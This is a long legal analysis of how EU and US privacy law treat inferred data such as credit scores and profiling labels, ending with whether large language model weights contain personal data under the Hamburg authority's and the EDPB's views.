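SCHUFA, a private German company, gives banks and other clients information about consumers' creditworthiness. Its score is a probability, such as the chance that a person will repay a loan. To calculate it, SCHUFA places the person in a group with similar characteristics and predicts that they will behave as the group's members have. Austrian Post rated people in much the same way.

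In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender had turned down a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and asked it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. Hesse's data protection authority refused to act against SCHUFA, and OQ went to court.

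The CJEU held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision. The German court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low, and the CJEU reasoned that a score with such a determining role significantly affects the person. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, nobody would have to explain the score, because SCHUFA could say that it had decided nothing and the bank generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated it.

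Article 22 therefore prohibits scoring of this kind unless the decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the controller, a law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or the person has given explicit consent. Even then, the person must at least be able to have a human intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. So OQ could take her dispute to SCHUFA as well as to the bank. If no exception applied, SCHUFA would have processed the score unlawfully, which is a ground for erasure under Article 17. The Court did not spell out that this ground applies to scores, but it follows from the text.

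How far this helps depends on what the recipient does with the score. According to MediaLaws' comment *The Schufa ruling*, the CJEU left the German court to decide whether the score had played a determining role in the decision to refuse OQ a loan, whether an exception applied, and whether SCHUFA met its conditions. A bank that seriously weighs a score against payslips and an interview may fall outside the ruling. A company that uses John's "gamer" label only to choose which advertisements he sees would usually fall outside it too.

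SCHUFA also argued before the CJEU that there was nothing left to decide because it had already erased the disputed score. The Court answered the question anyway. Erasing the score alone would have done little for OQ, because SCHUFA could calculate it again from the same data.

### Insolvency records and the scores calculated from them

On the same day, the CJEU ruled in *UF and AB v Land Hessen* (2023) on a record that feeds into credit scores. German courts had released UF and AB from their remaining debts after insolvency, and the official online register published these decisions for six months. SCHUFA copied them and kept them for three years, following an industry code of conduct that the data protection authority had approved. UF and AB asked SCHUFA to delete its copies, and it refused.

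The Court reasoned that German lawmakers, by choosing six months, had decided when the person's interests begin to outweigh the public's interest in the information. A discharge from debt is meant to let someone return to economic life, which is hard if agencies keep counting it against them. After six months SCHUFA therefore had no legitimate interest in keeping the record and had to erase it as soon as possible. The code of conduct could not justify keeping it longer than the GDPR allowed.

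The Court left the German court to decide whether SCHUFA needed its own copy during the first six months, while the public register was available. Even if it did, UF and AB could object, and SCHUFA would then have to prove that it had overriding grounds. The Court also held that national courts must fully review an authority's decision on a complaint, on the facts as well as the law, so people whose complaints fail can have a judge reconsider whether the agency should have erased the data.

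The judgment did not address scores that an agency had already calculated from the record. Suppose, with invented figures, that 78% of people with a recent discharge repay their loans, compared with 95% of otherwise similar people. SCHUFA gives UF a score of 78% and later deletes the record of the discharge. If SCHUFA keeps the 78% in her file, the deleted record still lowers her score.

The better view is that the agency has to stop using the old score. The Court objected both to agencies storing the discharge and to their using it as a negative factor, and the 78% score was calculated by counting the discharge against UF. The score is also personal data itself and needs its own legal basis. Any new score would have to leave out the discharge, which would give UF 95% in this example. No CJEU ruling has yet confirmed this, and the judgment does not require an agency to produce a replacement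 score if no client has asked for one.

The group's 78% figure would not change. UF's repayment history may be among the records used to calculate it, but the Court had no reason to consider whether SCHUFA should recalculate its statistics without her data.

### What an agency has to explain

A person can hardly dispute a credit score without knowing what went into it. In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile operator had refused CK a contract costing €10 a month because the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score that suggested very good credit, which was inconsistent with the refusal. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained enough, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling,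 declined to do so.

The CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. It could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, for example that she would have passed if one old debt had not been on file. The Court added that she could ask to see the profile the operator had received, and that the company had to explain why it differed from the one it had sent her.

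The judgment also limits the answer SCHUFA gave OQ. A company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, and the CJEU held that a member state cannot decide the matter in advance.

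An explanation mainly helps with erasure by showing people which record to challenge. If CK learns that she was refused the contract because of one old debt, she can seek erasure of that record and then ask for a new assessment, although the CJEU did not say that the company must carry one out. A duty to explain also does not require an agency to have a good reason. An agency that marks down people who have recently moved house can explain this clearly even if moving has little to do with paying a phone bill.

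### The right that Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed

Wachter and Mittelstadt had already proposed a remedy for this gap in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019). They call inferences "economy class" personal data because, in practice, people have weaker rights to see, correct, delete or object to them than they have over data they supplied themselves.

Wachter and Mittelstadt trace this to the CJEU's view of what data protection law is for. In the cases on residence permits and exam scripts, the Court let people check the data that went into an assessment but sent them elsewhere to challenge the assessment. Wachter and Mittelstadt accept that this made sense there, since it would be odd for a data protection authority to decide immigration appeals or mark exams. But there is often no appeal against what a private company concludes about someone. They argue that the right to contest an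 automated decision does not solve this, because a challenge succeeds only if the decision has broken some standard. Discrimination law sets one, but in many areas no rule limits how a company may evaluate people.

The proposed right would cover "high-risk" inferences. An inference is high-risk if it invades privacy or damages reputation, or is likely to. It is also high-risk if it is hard to verify, because it is a prediction or an opinion, and someone uses it for an important decision. Either condition would be enough, though the proposal leaves open whether the law should require both. An important decision is one with legal or similarly significant effects, as in Article 22, but the proposal would include decisions in which a human takes part.

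Before using such inferences on a large scale, the controller would have to justify three things:

- why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference;
- why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose or decision in question;
- whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

A lender that judges applicants by their Facebook friends might show that its method predicts defaults well without showing that friendships are an acceptable basis for refusing credit. A company that infers gambling addiction to target advertisements might also be accurate, but the advertisements could harm the people it identifies. Wachter and Mittelstadt do not want controllers alone to decide whether such inferences are acceptable.

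Afterwards, a person could challenge an inference as inaccurate, irrelevant or unreliable and supply further information, but the controller would not have to accept the challenge. If the inference is verifiable, such as that someone owns a home, proof that it is wrong should normally lead to a correction. If it is a prediction, the person could try to persuade the controller using its published justification.

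The proposed right would not give anyone control over the model behind an inference. Wachter and Mittelstadt compare a model to a marking guide that contains an answer copied from an earlier candidate's exam. That candidate might be able to have her answer removed if she were still identifiable, but she could not delete or rewrite the whole guide, which examiners use to mark everyone else. Wachter and Mittelstadt say the right to erasure could conceivably require a developer to remove a record from the training data and retrain the model. But they think intellectual property and trade secret law would probably defeat such a request if retraining took significant effort or disrupted the business.

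### Deleting, correcting or justifying an inference

Someone who disputes a credit score could want the agency to delete it, correct it or justify it.

As with Austrian Post's ratings, a person who has a ground for erasure does not have to prove the score wrong. Some commentators have argued that the right to erasure does not cover inferences, or that a company's investment in producing them should prevail. Wachter and Mittelstadt reply that almost any business could claim such an interest, and people could then delete only what they had provided themselves. The insolvency case partly supports them because the Court put the burden of proving overriding grounds on the agency, although the record there was a fact and not an inference.

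Even if a deleted score is not recalculated, a lender may treat an applicant without one as a risk. Copies may also survive elsewhere. Article 19 requires the controller to tell every recipient of the data about the erasure, unless this is impossible or involves disproportionate effort. In 2019 Wachter and Mittelstadt complained that people had to track down the recipients themselves, because companies could choose to name only categories of recipient. The CJEU largely closed that gap in January 2023, in another case against Austrian Post, when it held that people who ask are normally entitled to know the actual recipients.

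Correction fits best when there is a fact to compare the data with. If SCHUFA records a debt that UF never owed, she can prove the error and have the entry corrected. When an agency makes a prediction, there is no such fact yet. Suppose an agency predicts that Jade has a 20% chance of defaulting on a loan in the next five years. She can't prove today that she won't. Repaying the loan in full won't prove the prediction wrong either, because the agency expects 80 of every 100 people with that score to repay.

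The prediction can still be bad. If only 5 of every 100 people with Jade's score default, the agency has overstated the risk for all of them. One person's repayment cannot reveal this. That requires comparing scores with outcomes for the whole group, and the agency holds those records. This is a strong argument for making the controller demonstrate reliability before it uses the inference, instead of leaving each person to find the error.

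Short of correction, Article 16 also lets people complete incomplete data, including by adding a statement of their own. The EU's regulators gave the example of a patient who adds information to a profile that predicts heart disease. Silva Gomes (2025), in *Data subject rights in the era of AI*, applies the idea to data that are true but misleading. Her example is a person who faced proceedings over a debt that a third party turned out to owe. The record of the proceedings is accurate, but she would let the person add the outcome.

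Silva Gomes argues that rectification could become a key way to challenge AI inferences if its scope were clear, but that it has limits. Adding a statement to a disputed score leaves the score in place. The controller also has a large say in what counts as relevant, because accuracy and completeness depend on its purpose for using the data. She cites an adviser to the CJEU, Advocate General Collins, whose view in *Deldits* was that a person may have to produce whatever evidence is reasonably required to show that data are inaccurate. That is usually easy for a date of birth, but a person who disputes a 20% risk of default may have no such evidence.

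A duty to justify inferences would apply before the harm occurs and would protect people who never complain, including those who do not know about the inference. But a controller may justify an inference that the person still finds offensive or wrong, and the record then stays. The Austrian lawyer in the party-affinity case wanted the company to delete his "high" rating for the FPÖ, not defend it statistically.

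### Objections to the proposal

Companies could object that a published justification would reveal trade secrets. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive protects information that has commercial value because it is secret, if its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Wachter and Mittelstadt accept that this could include customer profiles, algorithms and forecasts about named people, and say the law would have to strike a fair balance. *Dun & Bradstreet* has since set out a way to strike that balance for explanations, in which the secret material goes to an authority or a court, and justifications could be handled the same way. Secrecy is a much weaker reason for refusing to delete a score, since deletion discloses nothing.

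The proposed right could also conflict with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, because a bank's view that someone is a poor risk is an opinion, and banks are generally free to choose their customers. Wachter and Mittelstadt answer that the right they propose would start a dialogue and leave the decision with the company. This protects the company's freedom, but the company could then keep an unreasonable inference unless a regulator had the power to reject its justification.

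The proposed right would limit the burden on business by covering only high-risk inferences and by letting companies explore data and develop methods before they have to justify anything. Its proponents point out that Germany had imposed similar duties on credit scoring since 2010. Scorers there had to use scientifically sound methods and relevant data, could not rely on addresses alone, and had to tell people if they used addresses. The burden would still be considerable, because so many commercial predictions could affect someone's privacy or reputation.

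Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, raises a philosophical objection. He argues that inferring something from legitimately obtained information cannot violate anyone's right to privacy. In one of his examples, Smith tells Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis. Tom knows that people on dialysis have kidney failure, so he concludes that Smith has it. Smith doesn't realise that this follows and doesn't want Tom to know. Mainz finds it hard to see what Tom has done wrong, because Tom obtained each piece of information legitimately and then merely thought about it, and having a thought does not violate anyone's rights.

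Mainz extends the argument to machine learning. In his example, Jones often tells his neighbour Tim about his pickup truck. Tim, a data scientist, trains a model on public data and learns that owners of that type of truck are very likely to vote Republican, so his computer predicts that Jones probably does too. Mainz sees no violation here either. He models his principle on the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of justice, in which a distribution of goods is just if it arose by just steps from a just starting point. He accepts that companies may have obtained much of their data illegitimately, and his principle does not cover those cases.

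Tim's example closely resembles what Austrian Post did, which the Austrian courts held unlawful. Mainz is making a moral argument, so the law alone cannot refute him. However, his point about private thoughts is weaker when a company stores its conclusion in a database and sells it. Wachter and Mittelstadt's earlier proposal rests on a wider idea of privacy that includes identity, reputation and control over how one presents oneself. People cannot manage how others see them if they cannot foresee what others will infer from a truck or a shopping habit.

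The proposal is vulnerable to Mainz's argument. If he is right, calling an inference "privacy-invasive" is not enough to justify restricting it when the underlying data were obtained properly. There would still be a case for regulating unverifiable predictions in important decisions, because that case depends on how the decisions affect people, not on whether anyone had a right to keep the conclusion private.

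### How much had become law by 2026

By late 2026 neither the EU's lawmakers nor the CJEU had adopted a general right to reasonable inferences, but several rules covered parts of it. In *OQ*, the CJEU held that a national law authorising automated scoring must require appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures and measures to minimise errors. This resembles the reliability part of the proposal, though it applies only to automated decisions under Article 22. Germany's current scoring law still requires relevant data and a recognised method. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that this law was compatible with the GDPR, because the law regulates how scores are used and not how they are calculated.

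The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, goes further for loans. It bars lenders from using information from social networks or special categories of data to assess creditworthiness. Lawmakers decided for themselves which data are an acceptable basis for an inference, rather than requiring each lender to justify its choice. When a lender uses automated processing, applicants can also obtain a human explanation, give their own view and ask for a review of the assessment and the decision.

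Outside California, which has its own rules on inferences, Minnesota is the US state that has come closest to providing the challenge that Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed. Since 31 July 2025, its Consumer Data Privacy Act has let people question the result of profiling that contributed to a significant decision about them. They can learn the reason for the result, review the data used and, where feasible, find out what they could have done to get a different decision. Connecticut introduced a similar right on 1 July 2026, but it limits correction and re-evaluation to decisions about housing.

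Under Minnesota's law, a person can have inaccurate data corrected and a decision that a company based on it re-evaluated, a point the European judgments leave open. This would not help someone in UF's position, whose record was accurate but too old to keep. The law also exempts data that the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates, so it does not cover most conventional credit scores.

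## California: inferences are personal information, but deletion is narrower

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), which took effect in January 2020, explicitly includes inferences in its definition of personal information, whereas the European courts had to decide whether a general definition of personal data covered them. The Act gives California residents a right to know what personal information a business holds about them and a right to have some of it deleted. It applies to companies that take in more than about $25 million a year, trade in the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn at least half their revenue from that trade. It does not apply to government bodies or non-profit organisations.

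The CCPA defines personal information as information that identifies a particular consumer or household, relates to them or could reasonably be linked to them. Its examples include names, purchase histories and location data. Another example, now in section 1798.140(v)(1)(K), is any inference that a business draws from information of these kinds "to create a profile about a consumer". The profile can reflect traits such as the person's preferences, behaviour, attitudes, intelligence or abilities. If a retailer infers from John's purchases that he is a gamer and files that label under his name, the label closely fits this clause.

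### The Attorney General's two conditions

State Assembly member Kevin Kiley asked whether businesses must disclose the inferences they generate themselves. California Attorney General Rob Bonta and a deputy, Susan Duncan Lee, answered in *Opinion No. 20-303* (2022) that they must, unless an exception applies. Attorney General opinions do not bind courts, but judges give them weight.

The opinion sets two conditions. First, the business must have drawn the inference from the kinds of information the definition lists. This condition is easy to meet, because the list is long and the source does not matter. The business may have gathered the information from the consumer, found it in public records, bought it from a broker or inferred it using its own method.

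Second, the business must use the inference to create a profile, which Bonta and Lee say means predicting a salient characteristic of the consumer. Their example is a company that combines a customer's details with online postal information to find the nine-digit zip code for a delivery. If the company then deletes the code and never uses it to identify or predict anything about the customer, it has no inference to disclose. But if it used the code to guess the customer's income, the guess would be part of a profile.

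The GDPR has no such condition, since purpose is only one of the ways information can relate to a person. But the practical difference may be small because California's list is not exhaustive. An inference that creates no profile could still be personal information under the general definition if it describes someone, and a zip code is part of an address while the company holds it.

On Bonta and Lee's reading, a business must also disclose inferences it draws from public records, even though the CCPA does not treat publicly available information as personal information. If a retailer sees in a property register that John has just bought a house and labels him "likely to buy furniture", it must tell him about the label but need not disclose the register entry. A business could object that the clause on inferences covers only those drawn from information "identified in this subdivision", and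 that the same subdivision excludes public records. Bonta and Lee answer that the subdivision's list includes information of a kind that is often public, such as records of property, and draws no distinction between public and private sources.

Businesses had also argued that disclosing inferences could reveal trade secrets. Bonta and Lee replied that nobody had given the Attorney General a concrete example. An algorithm may be a trade secret, but the business has to disclose only the result for one person. If it claims that the result is also secret, it must prove this and explain the refusal with more than a blanket reference to "proprietary information".

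### Information collected "from" the consumer

California's deletion right is easier to use than Article 17 in one respect, because the consumer needs no ground for the request. The business must delete unless an exception applies. But throughout 2026 the right has covered only personal information that the business collected "from the consumer".

Bonta and Lee's argument depends on that word. Kiley had suggested in his letter that a business generates inferences internally and does not collect them from the consumer. Bonta and Lee did not dispute this, but answered that the right to know covers information collected "about" the consumer, and that a business collects an inference about someone when it creates one. Elsewhere, they described the deletion right as covering what a business collects "from" consumers. Together, these passages suggest that John can find out about his "gamer" label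 but cannot have it deleted. Bonta and Lee never said so, because Kiley had asked only about the right to know.

John could reasonably argue that a label calculated entirely from his own purchases is information collected from him in another form, and that deleting the purchases but keeping the label would defeat the purpose of his request. But this is probably the weaker reading, because the CCPA uses "from" in one section and "about" in another, and courts usually assume that lawmakers meant something by such a difference.

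Official accounts agree that the deletion right is narrow, but they discuss data from third parties, not inferences a business made itself. *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026), from the state's privacy regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy), explains that a business need not delete information it obtained from a third party. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) described the right more narrowly, as covering only data that consumers "have provided directly to a business", which would clearly exclude inferences.

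### What changes in January 2027

On 27 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 923, which CalPrivacy sponsored. From 1 January 2027, the deletion right will cover information collected "from or about the consumer". If creating an inference counts as collecting information about someone, as Bonta and Lee held, John will be able to have the label deleted.

The new wording does not mention inferences. The bill's text (published by CalMatters, 2026) gives data bought from third parties as the reason for the change, but it also declares that the right should apply to all personal information about the consumer, "regardless of source". A business that wanted to keep its own inferences would have to explain why they fall outside the definition of personal information about the consumer, which would be difficult given how that definition is written.

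The bill leaves the existing exceptions in place. For example, a business may keep what it reasonably needs to complete a transaction, maintain security or comply with a legal obligation. Another exception allows purely internal uses that fit the consumer's expectations, given their relationship with the business. A retailer might rely on it to keep John's label for its own recommendations, but not to sell the label. Keeping it would be harder to justify if the retailer had combined his purchases with data he did not know it had. The research exception is narrower than the GDPR's because it requires the consumer's informed consent.

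For information that did not come from the consumer, a business complies if it keeps only a record of the request and the minimum data needed to ensure that the rest "remains deleted". Business groups wanted the option to stop using the data instead of deleting them. Sixteen other states allow this, according to *California’s 2027 Privacy Bills Explained (SB 923, SB 690, and AB 2561)* (2026), a blog post by Sourcepoint, which sells privacy software. The Assembly committee rejected this option because voters had approved a right to deletion as well as a right to stop the sale of data.

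The duty to keep information deleted could help when a business can recalculate a deleted inference. However, Sourcepoint notes that the bill does not specify how often a business must check its incoming data. It is also unclear whether a business's own inference counts as information from another source.

Public information remains a larger gap. The retailer that labelled John "likely to buy furniture" would have to delete the label but could keep the property record and draw the same conclusion again. The Assembly committee also said that businesses can keep data they scrape from the internet, because "publicly available" includes information passed on by someone the consumer shared it with, if the consumer did not restrict it to a particular audience. Senate Bill 435 would have removed that part of the definition, but a committee held the bill in August 2026, according to LegiScan's *Bill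 Text* (2026).

### Personal information inside an AI system

Lawmakers had already amended the definition of personal information in 2024 through Assembly Bill 1008. The amendment took effect on 1 January 2025, according to the *California Legislative Session Roundup* by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group. Personal information can now exist in physical formats such as paper, digital formats such as text files, and "abstract digital formats", which include compressed or encrypted files and "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information".

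A staff memo by CalPrivacy (2024) described the bill as emphasizing that personal information can take these forms, so on that view it mainly confirmed what the definition already covered. A coalition that included the Computer & Communications Industry Association disagreed and asked Newsom for a veto. Its letter, published by CCIA (2024), called the clause on AI systems "inaccurate and misleading" and objected that the bill did not define "AI systems". After Newsom signed the bill, Francis, Do and Gray, in *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?*, an analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum, also found that it introduced ambiguities.

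It is fairly clear that a developer cannot refuse a request merely because the information is in a model rather than a file. But the clause creates no new right, and it does not by itself require a developer to retrain or delete a model. The US Federal Trade Commission, by contrast, ordered the photo app company Everalbum to delete models built from users' photos.

The law also does not define weights as personal information. An earlier version did list "the model weights of artificial neural networks", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The final wording refers to systems, and an AI system can include an output filter as well as the model. A developer that blocks answers about John could therefore argue that its system is no longer capable of outputting his information, even though the weights have not changed. That argument fails if someone can get the same answer by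 rewording the question. It is less clear whether the argument holds if the filter works but the weights could still produce the answer without it.

Suppose that a chatbot tells people that John spends his nights gaming. What he can demand depends on where the statement came from:

- **His own conversations:** If John told the chatbot about his gaming and the developer trained the model on what he typed, the developer collected the information from him. The deletion right covers it even in 2026, subject to the exceptions.
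- **A public post:** If the developer scraped a post that John had made public, the information is probably "publicly available" and so not personal information in any format. The Senate committee's account shows that an earlier version of the bill would have excluded mass scraping from that term, but the Assembly committee's 2026 analysis still treats scraped data as public.
- **An inference by the model:** If the model worked the statement out from other details, it might count as an inference under the CCPA. But the opinion's second condition requires a profile, and it is unclear whether one answer to one question creates a profile if nobody stores or uses it.

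The amendment also leaves generalisations outside the law. The CCPA does not count "aggregate consumer information" as personal information. The text passed by the California Legislature defines this as information about a group or category of consumers that no longer identifies individuals and that nobody could reasonably link to them. A general statistic about teenage gamers is therefore excluded, as it is in Europe. In one respect California starts from a broader view than some European regulators, such as Hamburg's data protection authority, which holds that language models store no personal data.

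### One request to every data broker

The Delete Act of 2023 covers data brokers, which California law defines as businesses that knowingly collect and sell the personal information of consumers with whom they have no direct relationship. The Act required CalPrivacy to build a website where residents can ask every registered broker at once to delete their personal information. The site, called the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), opened to the public in January 2026, and brokers have had to process its requests since 1 August.

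Under section 7613 of CalPrivacy's regulations, *Data Broker Registration and Accessible Deletion Mechanism*, a broker must delete a person's information, including "inferences based in whole or in part" on data from third parties or on data the person supplied other than by dealing with the broker directly. The broker may keep what it collected in a direct, "first-party" dealing with the person.

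Suppose a company runs an online shop and also sells data about people who have never used it. John has bought games from the shop, and the company has bought data about his household. If it labelled him a gamer using both sources, it must delete the label. If it used only his purchases, the regulations allow it to keep the label. The right to know covers everything in this table, but the deletion rules differ:

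| What the company holds about John | CCPA deletion in 2026 | CCPA deletion from January 2027 | Delete Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases he made from its shop | Yes | Yes | No |
| Household data it bought | No | Yes | Yes |
| A label based only on his purchases | Probably not | Probably | No |
| A label based partly on bought data | Probably not | Probably | Yes |

The exceptions in each law still apply. Both laws also leave out much of the credit industry, because the CCPA exempts information that the federal credit reporting law governs and the Delete Act excludes companies to the extent that that law covers them.

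To process requests, a broker has to download a list from the platform at least every 45 days. CalPrivacy runs each identifier on the list through a hash function, which always turns the same input into the same string of characters, so the broker does not receive readable names or email addresses. The broker puts its own records into a standard format, so that "Björn O'Connor-López" becomes "bjornoconnorlopez". It then applies the same function and looks for matching strings.

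An inference can survive a deletion request if the broker fails to match the request to it. If a broker files John's inferred label only under his phone's advertising identifier, it will find the label only if he included that identifier in his request. If John and his sister share a phone number that the broker links to both of them, the broker must stop selling information about either of them but does not have to delete it.

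The regulations treat information as deleted if a business erases, deidentifies or aggregates it. Ausloos and colleagues argued that in Europe anonymising data should not satisfy an erasure request. In California, a broker can remove John's label and still count him in its statistics about gamers. But the regulations do more than Article 17 to prevent the broker from collecting the information again. The broker must keep enough data to recognise him, and it must compare new records with the deletion lists before selling them.

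A broker must also direct its service providers and contractors to delete the data, but the regulations don't require it to direct buyers to do the same. Some buyers may be AI developers. A later California law, Senate Bill 361, requires brokers to state whether they sold or shared data with a developer of generative AI in the past year, according to a summary by Plural, a service that tracks legislation. That may help John find out where his data went, but it doesn't remove the data from a model.

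### Early figures and enforcement

*California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure* (Smalley, 2026) reported that more than 600,000 Californians had used the platform by late November 2026, with an average of over 200 deletions each, or more than 120 million in total. But in the first week of August, only about 30% of registered brokers were processing requests, according to the compliance vendor Clym, which cited IAPP's coverage of a meeting.

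Tobin (2026), in *The Fine Print* on a privacy app company's blog, points out that these totals rely on the brokers' own reports. For each request, a broker reports one of four results: deleted, opted out of sale, exempt or not found. "Deleted" can describe a single phone number or a detailed profile with dozens of inferences, so the published figures do not show how many inferences were deleted. Independent audits will take place every three years from 2028. Tobin suggests that auditors compare a sample of "deleted" reports with what the broker still holds, which would be a good way to check for leftover inferences.

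The fine is $200 per request for each day the information remains undeleted, according to *DROP Is Now Live*, a note by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. A broker that ignored 1,000 requests for 30 days could owe $6 million.

### Colorado's 24-hour limit

Under California's laws, someone has to make a request before a business deletes an inference. Colorado sets a deadline for deleting some sensitive inferences, which protects people who never learn that a company has made one. Colorado's privacy rules call conclusions about matters such as religion or health "sensitive data inferences". The law firm Davis+Gilbert, describing the 2022 draft, gives the example of a company inferring someone's religion from a dietary restriction. The company normally needs consent, but there is an exception for people over 13.

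To use the exception, the company must permanently delete the inference within 24 hours of collecting it or when it finishes the processing, whichever is earlier. Under *4 Colo. Code Regs. § 904-3-6.10*, it also may not share the inference, even with its affiliates, or use the data for any purpose other than the one it disclosed. Its privacy notice must describe the inferences and the deletion timeline.

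Austrian Post could not have sold its party ratings under such an exception. But Colorado's list of sensitive data leaves out political opinions, so the exception's conditions would not have applied to the ratings. The 24-hour limit also restricts how long a company keeps an inference but not how often it makes one.

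## Hamburg and the European board: whether model weights hold personal data

California's definition of personal information mentions AI systems, but the GDPR does not mention them. In the EU, John can have something erased from a model's weights only if the weights contain personal data under the general definition in Article 4(1). In 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots, stores no personal data. But the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) concluded the same year that a model trained on personal data may well contain some, and that a developer who claims otherwise has to prove it.

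If Hamburg is right, John can make demands only about what people type into a chatbot and what it replies. Under the EDPB's view, his request may also reach the weights, and a regulator could order the developer to delete the model.

### Hamburg's argument from tokens

The Hamburg authority's (HmbBfDI) discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, distinguishes an LLM from the system around it. A chatbot also has an interface, filters and sometimes a search tool that adds web pages or database entries to the user's question. HmbBfDI accepts that the whole system can process personal data, but its argument concerns only the model.

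Before an LLM processes text, a program splits it into tokens, which are usually shorter than a word and come from a fixed list of several tens of thousands, and replaces each token with a number. HmbBfDI's example is the sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied"), which becomes "M", "ia", "Mü", "ller", "hat", "gel", "ogen" and a full stop. The same tokens appear in unrelated words. For example, "gel" followed by "b" makes "gelb" ("yellow").

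The model represents each token as an embedding, a list of numbers that places it in relation to other tokens. Training adjusts these relationships, so that in some contexts the model gives "ller" a higher probability after "Mü" than "he", which would make "Mühe" ("effort"). HmbBfDI regards this as knowledge of German, not of any woman called Mia Müller. The model does not store her name but generates it anew each time.

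HmbBfDI also rejects a comparison with encrypted files. Anyone with the right key can restore an encrypted text completely, but no key restores an LLM's training data.

This is a good argument against treating a model as a database in disguise. It is weaker as an account of what the weights can hold, because it looks mainly at which token tends to follow which. An LLM predicts each token from all the tokens before it, and the probability it gives to a whole passage is the product of those predictions:

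P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

In an invented example, someone types "Mia Müller's phone number is" and the number has eight digits, each of them one token. A model with no information about her might give every digit a probability of 10%, so its chance of producing the right number is one in 100 million. A model that has memorised the number might give each correct digit 95%, which makes the chance 0.95⁸, or about 66%. The digits are meaningless on their own in both models, but the second model's weights make her number the likely answer, and no general pattern in German or in phone numbers explains that.

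### Hamburg's reading of the case law

The CJEU has classified IP addresses, exam answers, vehicle identification numbers and the string that encodes a website visitor's privacy choices as personal data, at least for someone who can identify the person. HmbBfDI argues that all of these serve to connect information with a particular person or that person's property. A vehicle identification number, for example, identifies one car, which leads to its owner. HmbBfDI argues that tokens and embeddings have no such function and therefore do not "relate" to anyone. On this view, it does not matter what means someone might have of identifying a person.

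The exam case is a problem for Hamburg's argument, because an examiner's comment met the test of content, purpose or effect even though it was not an identifier. If a model can reliably produce Mia's phone number, the content it holds is about her in the same sense.

HmbBfDI knew that researchers had made LLMs reproduce training data, including information about people, and gave several reasons for discounting this. An output that matches the training data may be a coincidence, since LLMs produce plausible text. Reproduction also typically takes a targeted attack, and under the CJEU's 2016 *Breyer* judgment, on IP addresses, a means of identifying someone does not count if the law prohibits it or it takes disproportionate time, cost and labour. HmbBfDI thought attacks could be excluded on both grounds. Bypassing a developer's safeguards might be an offence in Germany, and an attacker needs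 expertise, plus the training data to check whether an output is real. One research team had put the cost of an attack at $200, but HmbBfDI pointed out that this covered only 25 million queries, not the skilled work or comparing the results with nine terabytes of text.

A researcher needs the training data to measure memorisation, but someone who wants Mia's phone number can check the model's answer by ringing the number. The costs also reflect 2024 methods, while the regulators' test of identifiability takes future technology into account.

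As a result, people's rights apply to a system's inputs and outputs. If a chatbot gives John false information about himself, he can ask the organisation running it for access, correction and, where he has a ground, erasure. Data protection law does not apply to the organisation's storage of the model on its server. HmbBfDI also considers that a developer's unlawful training of the model does not affect whether using it is lawful.

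Hamburg's position has one advantage for inferences. It treats every statement as newly produced by the system, so John does not have to show whether the model recalled a claim about him or inferred it. Either way, he has the same rights over the output and cannot demand a change to the weights.

### The EDPB's test for an anonymous model

In September 2024 Ireland's data protection authority, which supervises many large technology companies, asked the EDPB for a common position. The EDPB answered in December with *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The opinion guides national authorities, who have to judge each model individually.

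The EDPB considers that a model can never be anonymous if it is designed to provide information about the people in its training data, such as a voice model trained on one person's recordings to imitate them. In other models, information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters, and it can relate to a person even if only software can recover it. Tokens and embeddings can therefore contain personal data even though they are numbers, but this does not settle whether a particular model retains anything about a particular person.

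A developer can treat its model as anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant for every person whose data it used in training:

- that someone could extract the person's data directly from the model;
- that someone could obtain the data by querying it, intentionally or not.

The EDPB applies Recital 26's test of reasonably likely means and relies on the same line of CJEU judgments as Hamburg. Hamburg used those judgments to discount attacks on LLMs in general, whereas the EDPB expects evidence about each model. Its standard is demanding because it must be met "for every person". A developer who trains a model on the records of a million people fails it if an outsider can readily extract one of those records.

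### The evidence a developer has to produce

The EDPB lists evidence from each stage of development, though no single item is decisive. An authority can ask which sources the developer excluded, whether it removed names or replaced them with codes, and whether it trained the model in a way that limits memorisation. It can also ask how the size of the training dataset compares with the number of parameters, since a model with many parameters and few records can memorise them more easily.

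The developer should also have tested its model against attacks. One of these is membership inference, which tries to determine whether a given record was in the training data, for example by checking whether the model makes unusually small errors on it. Passing a test shows only that the model resists that kind of attack. If the documents do not show that the developer took effective measures, the authority can find that the developer breached its duty under Article 5(2) to demonstrate compliance.

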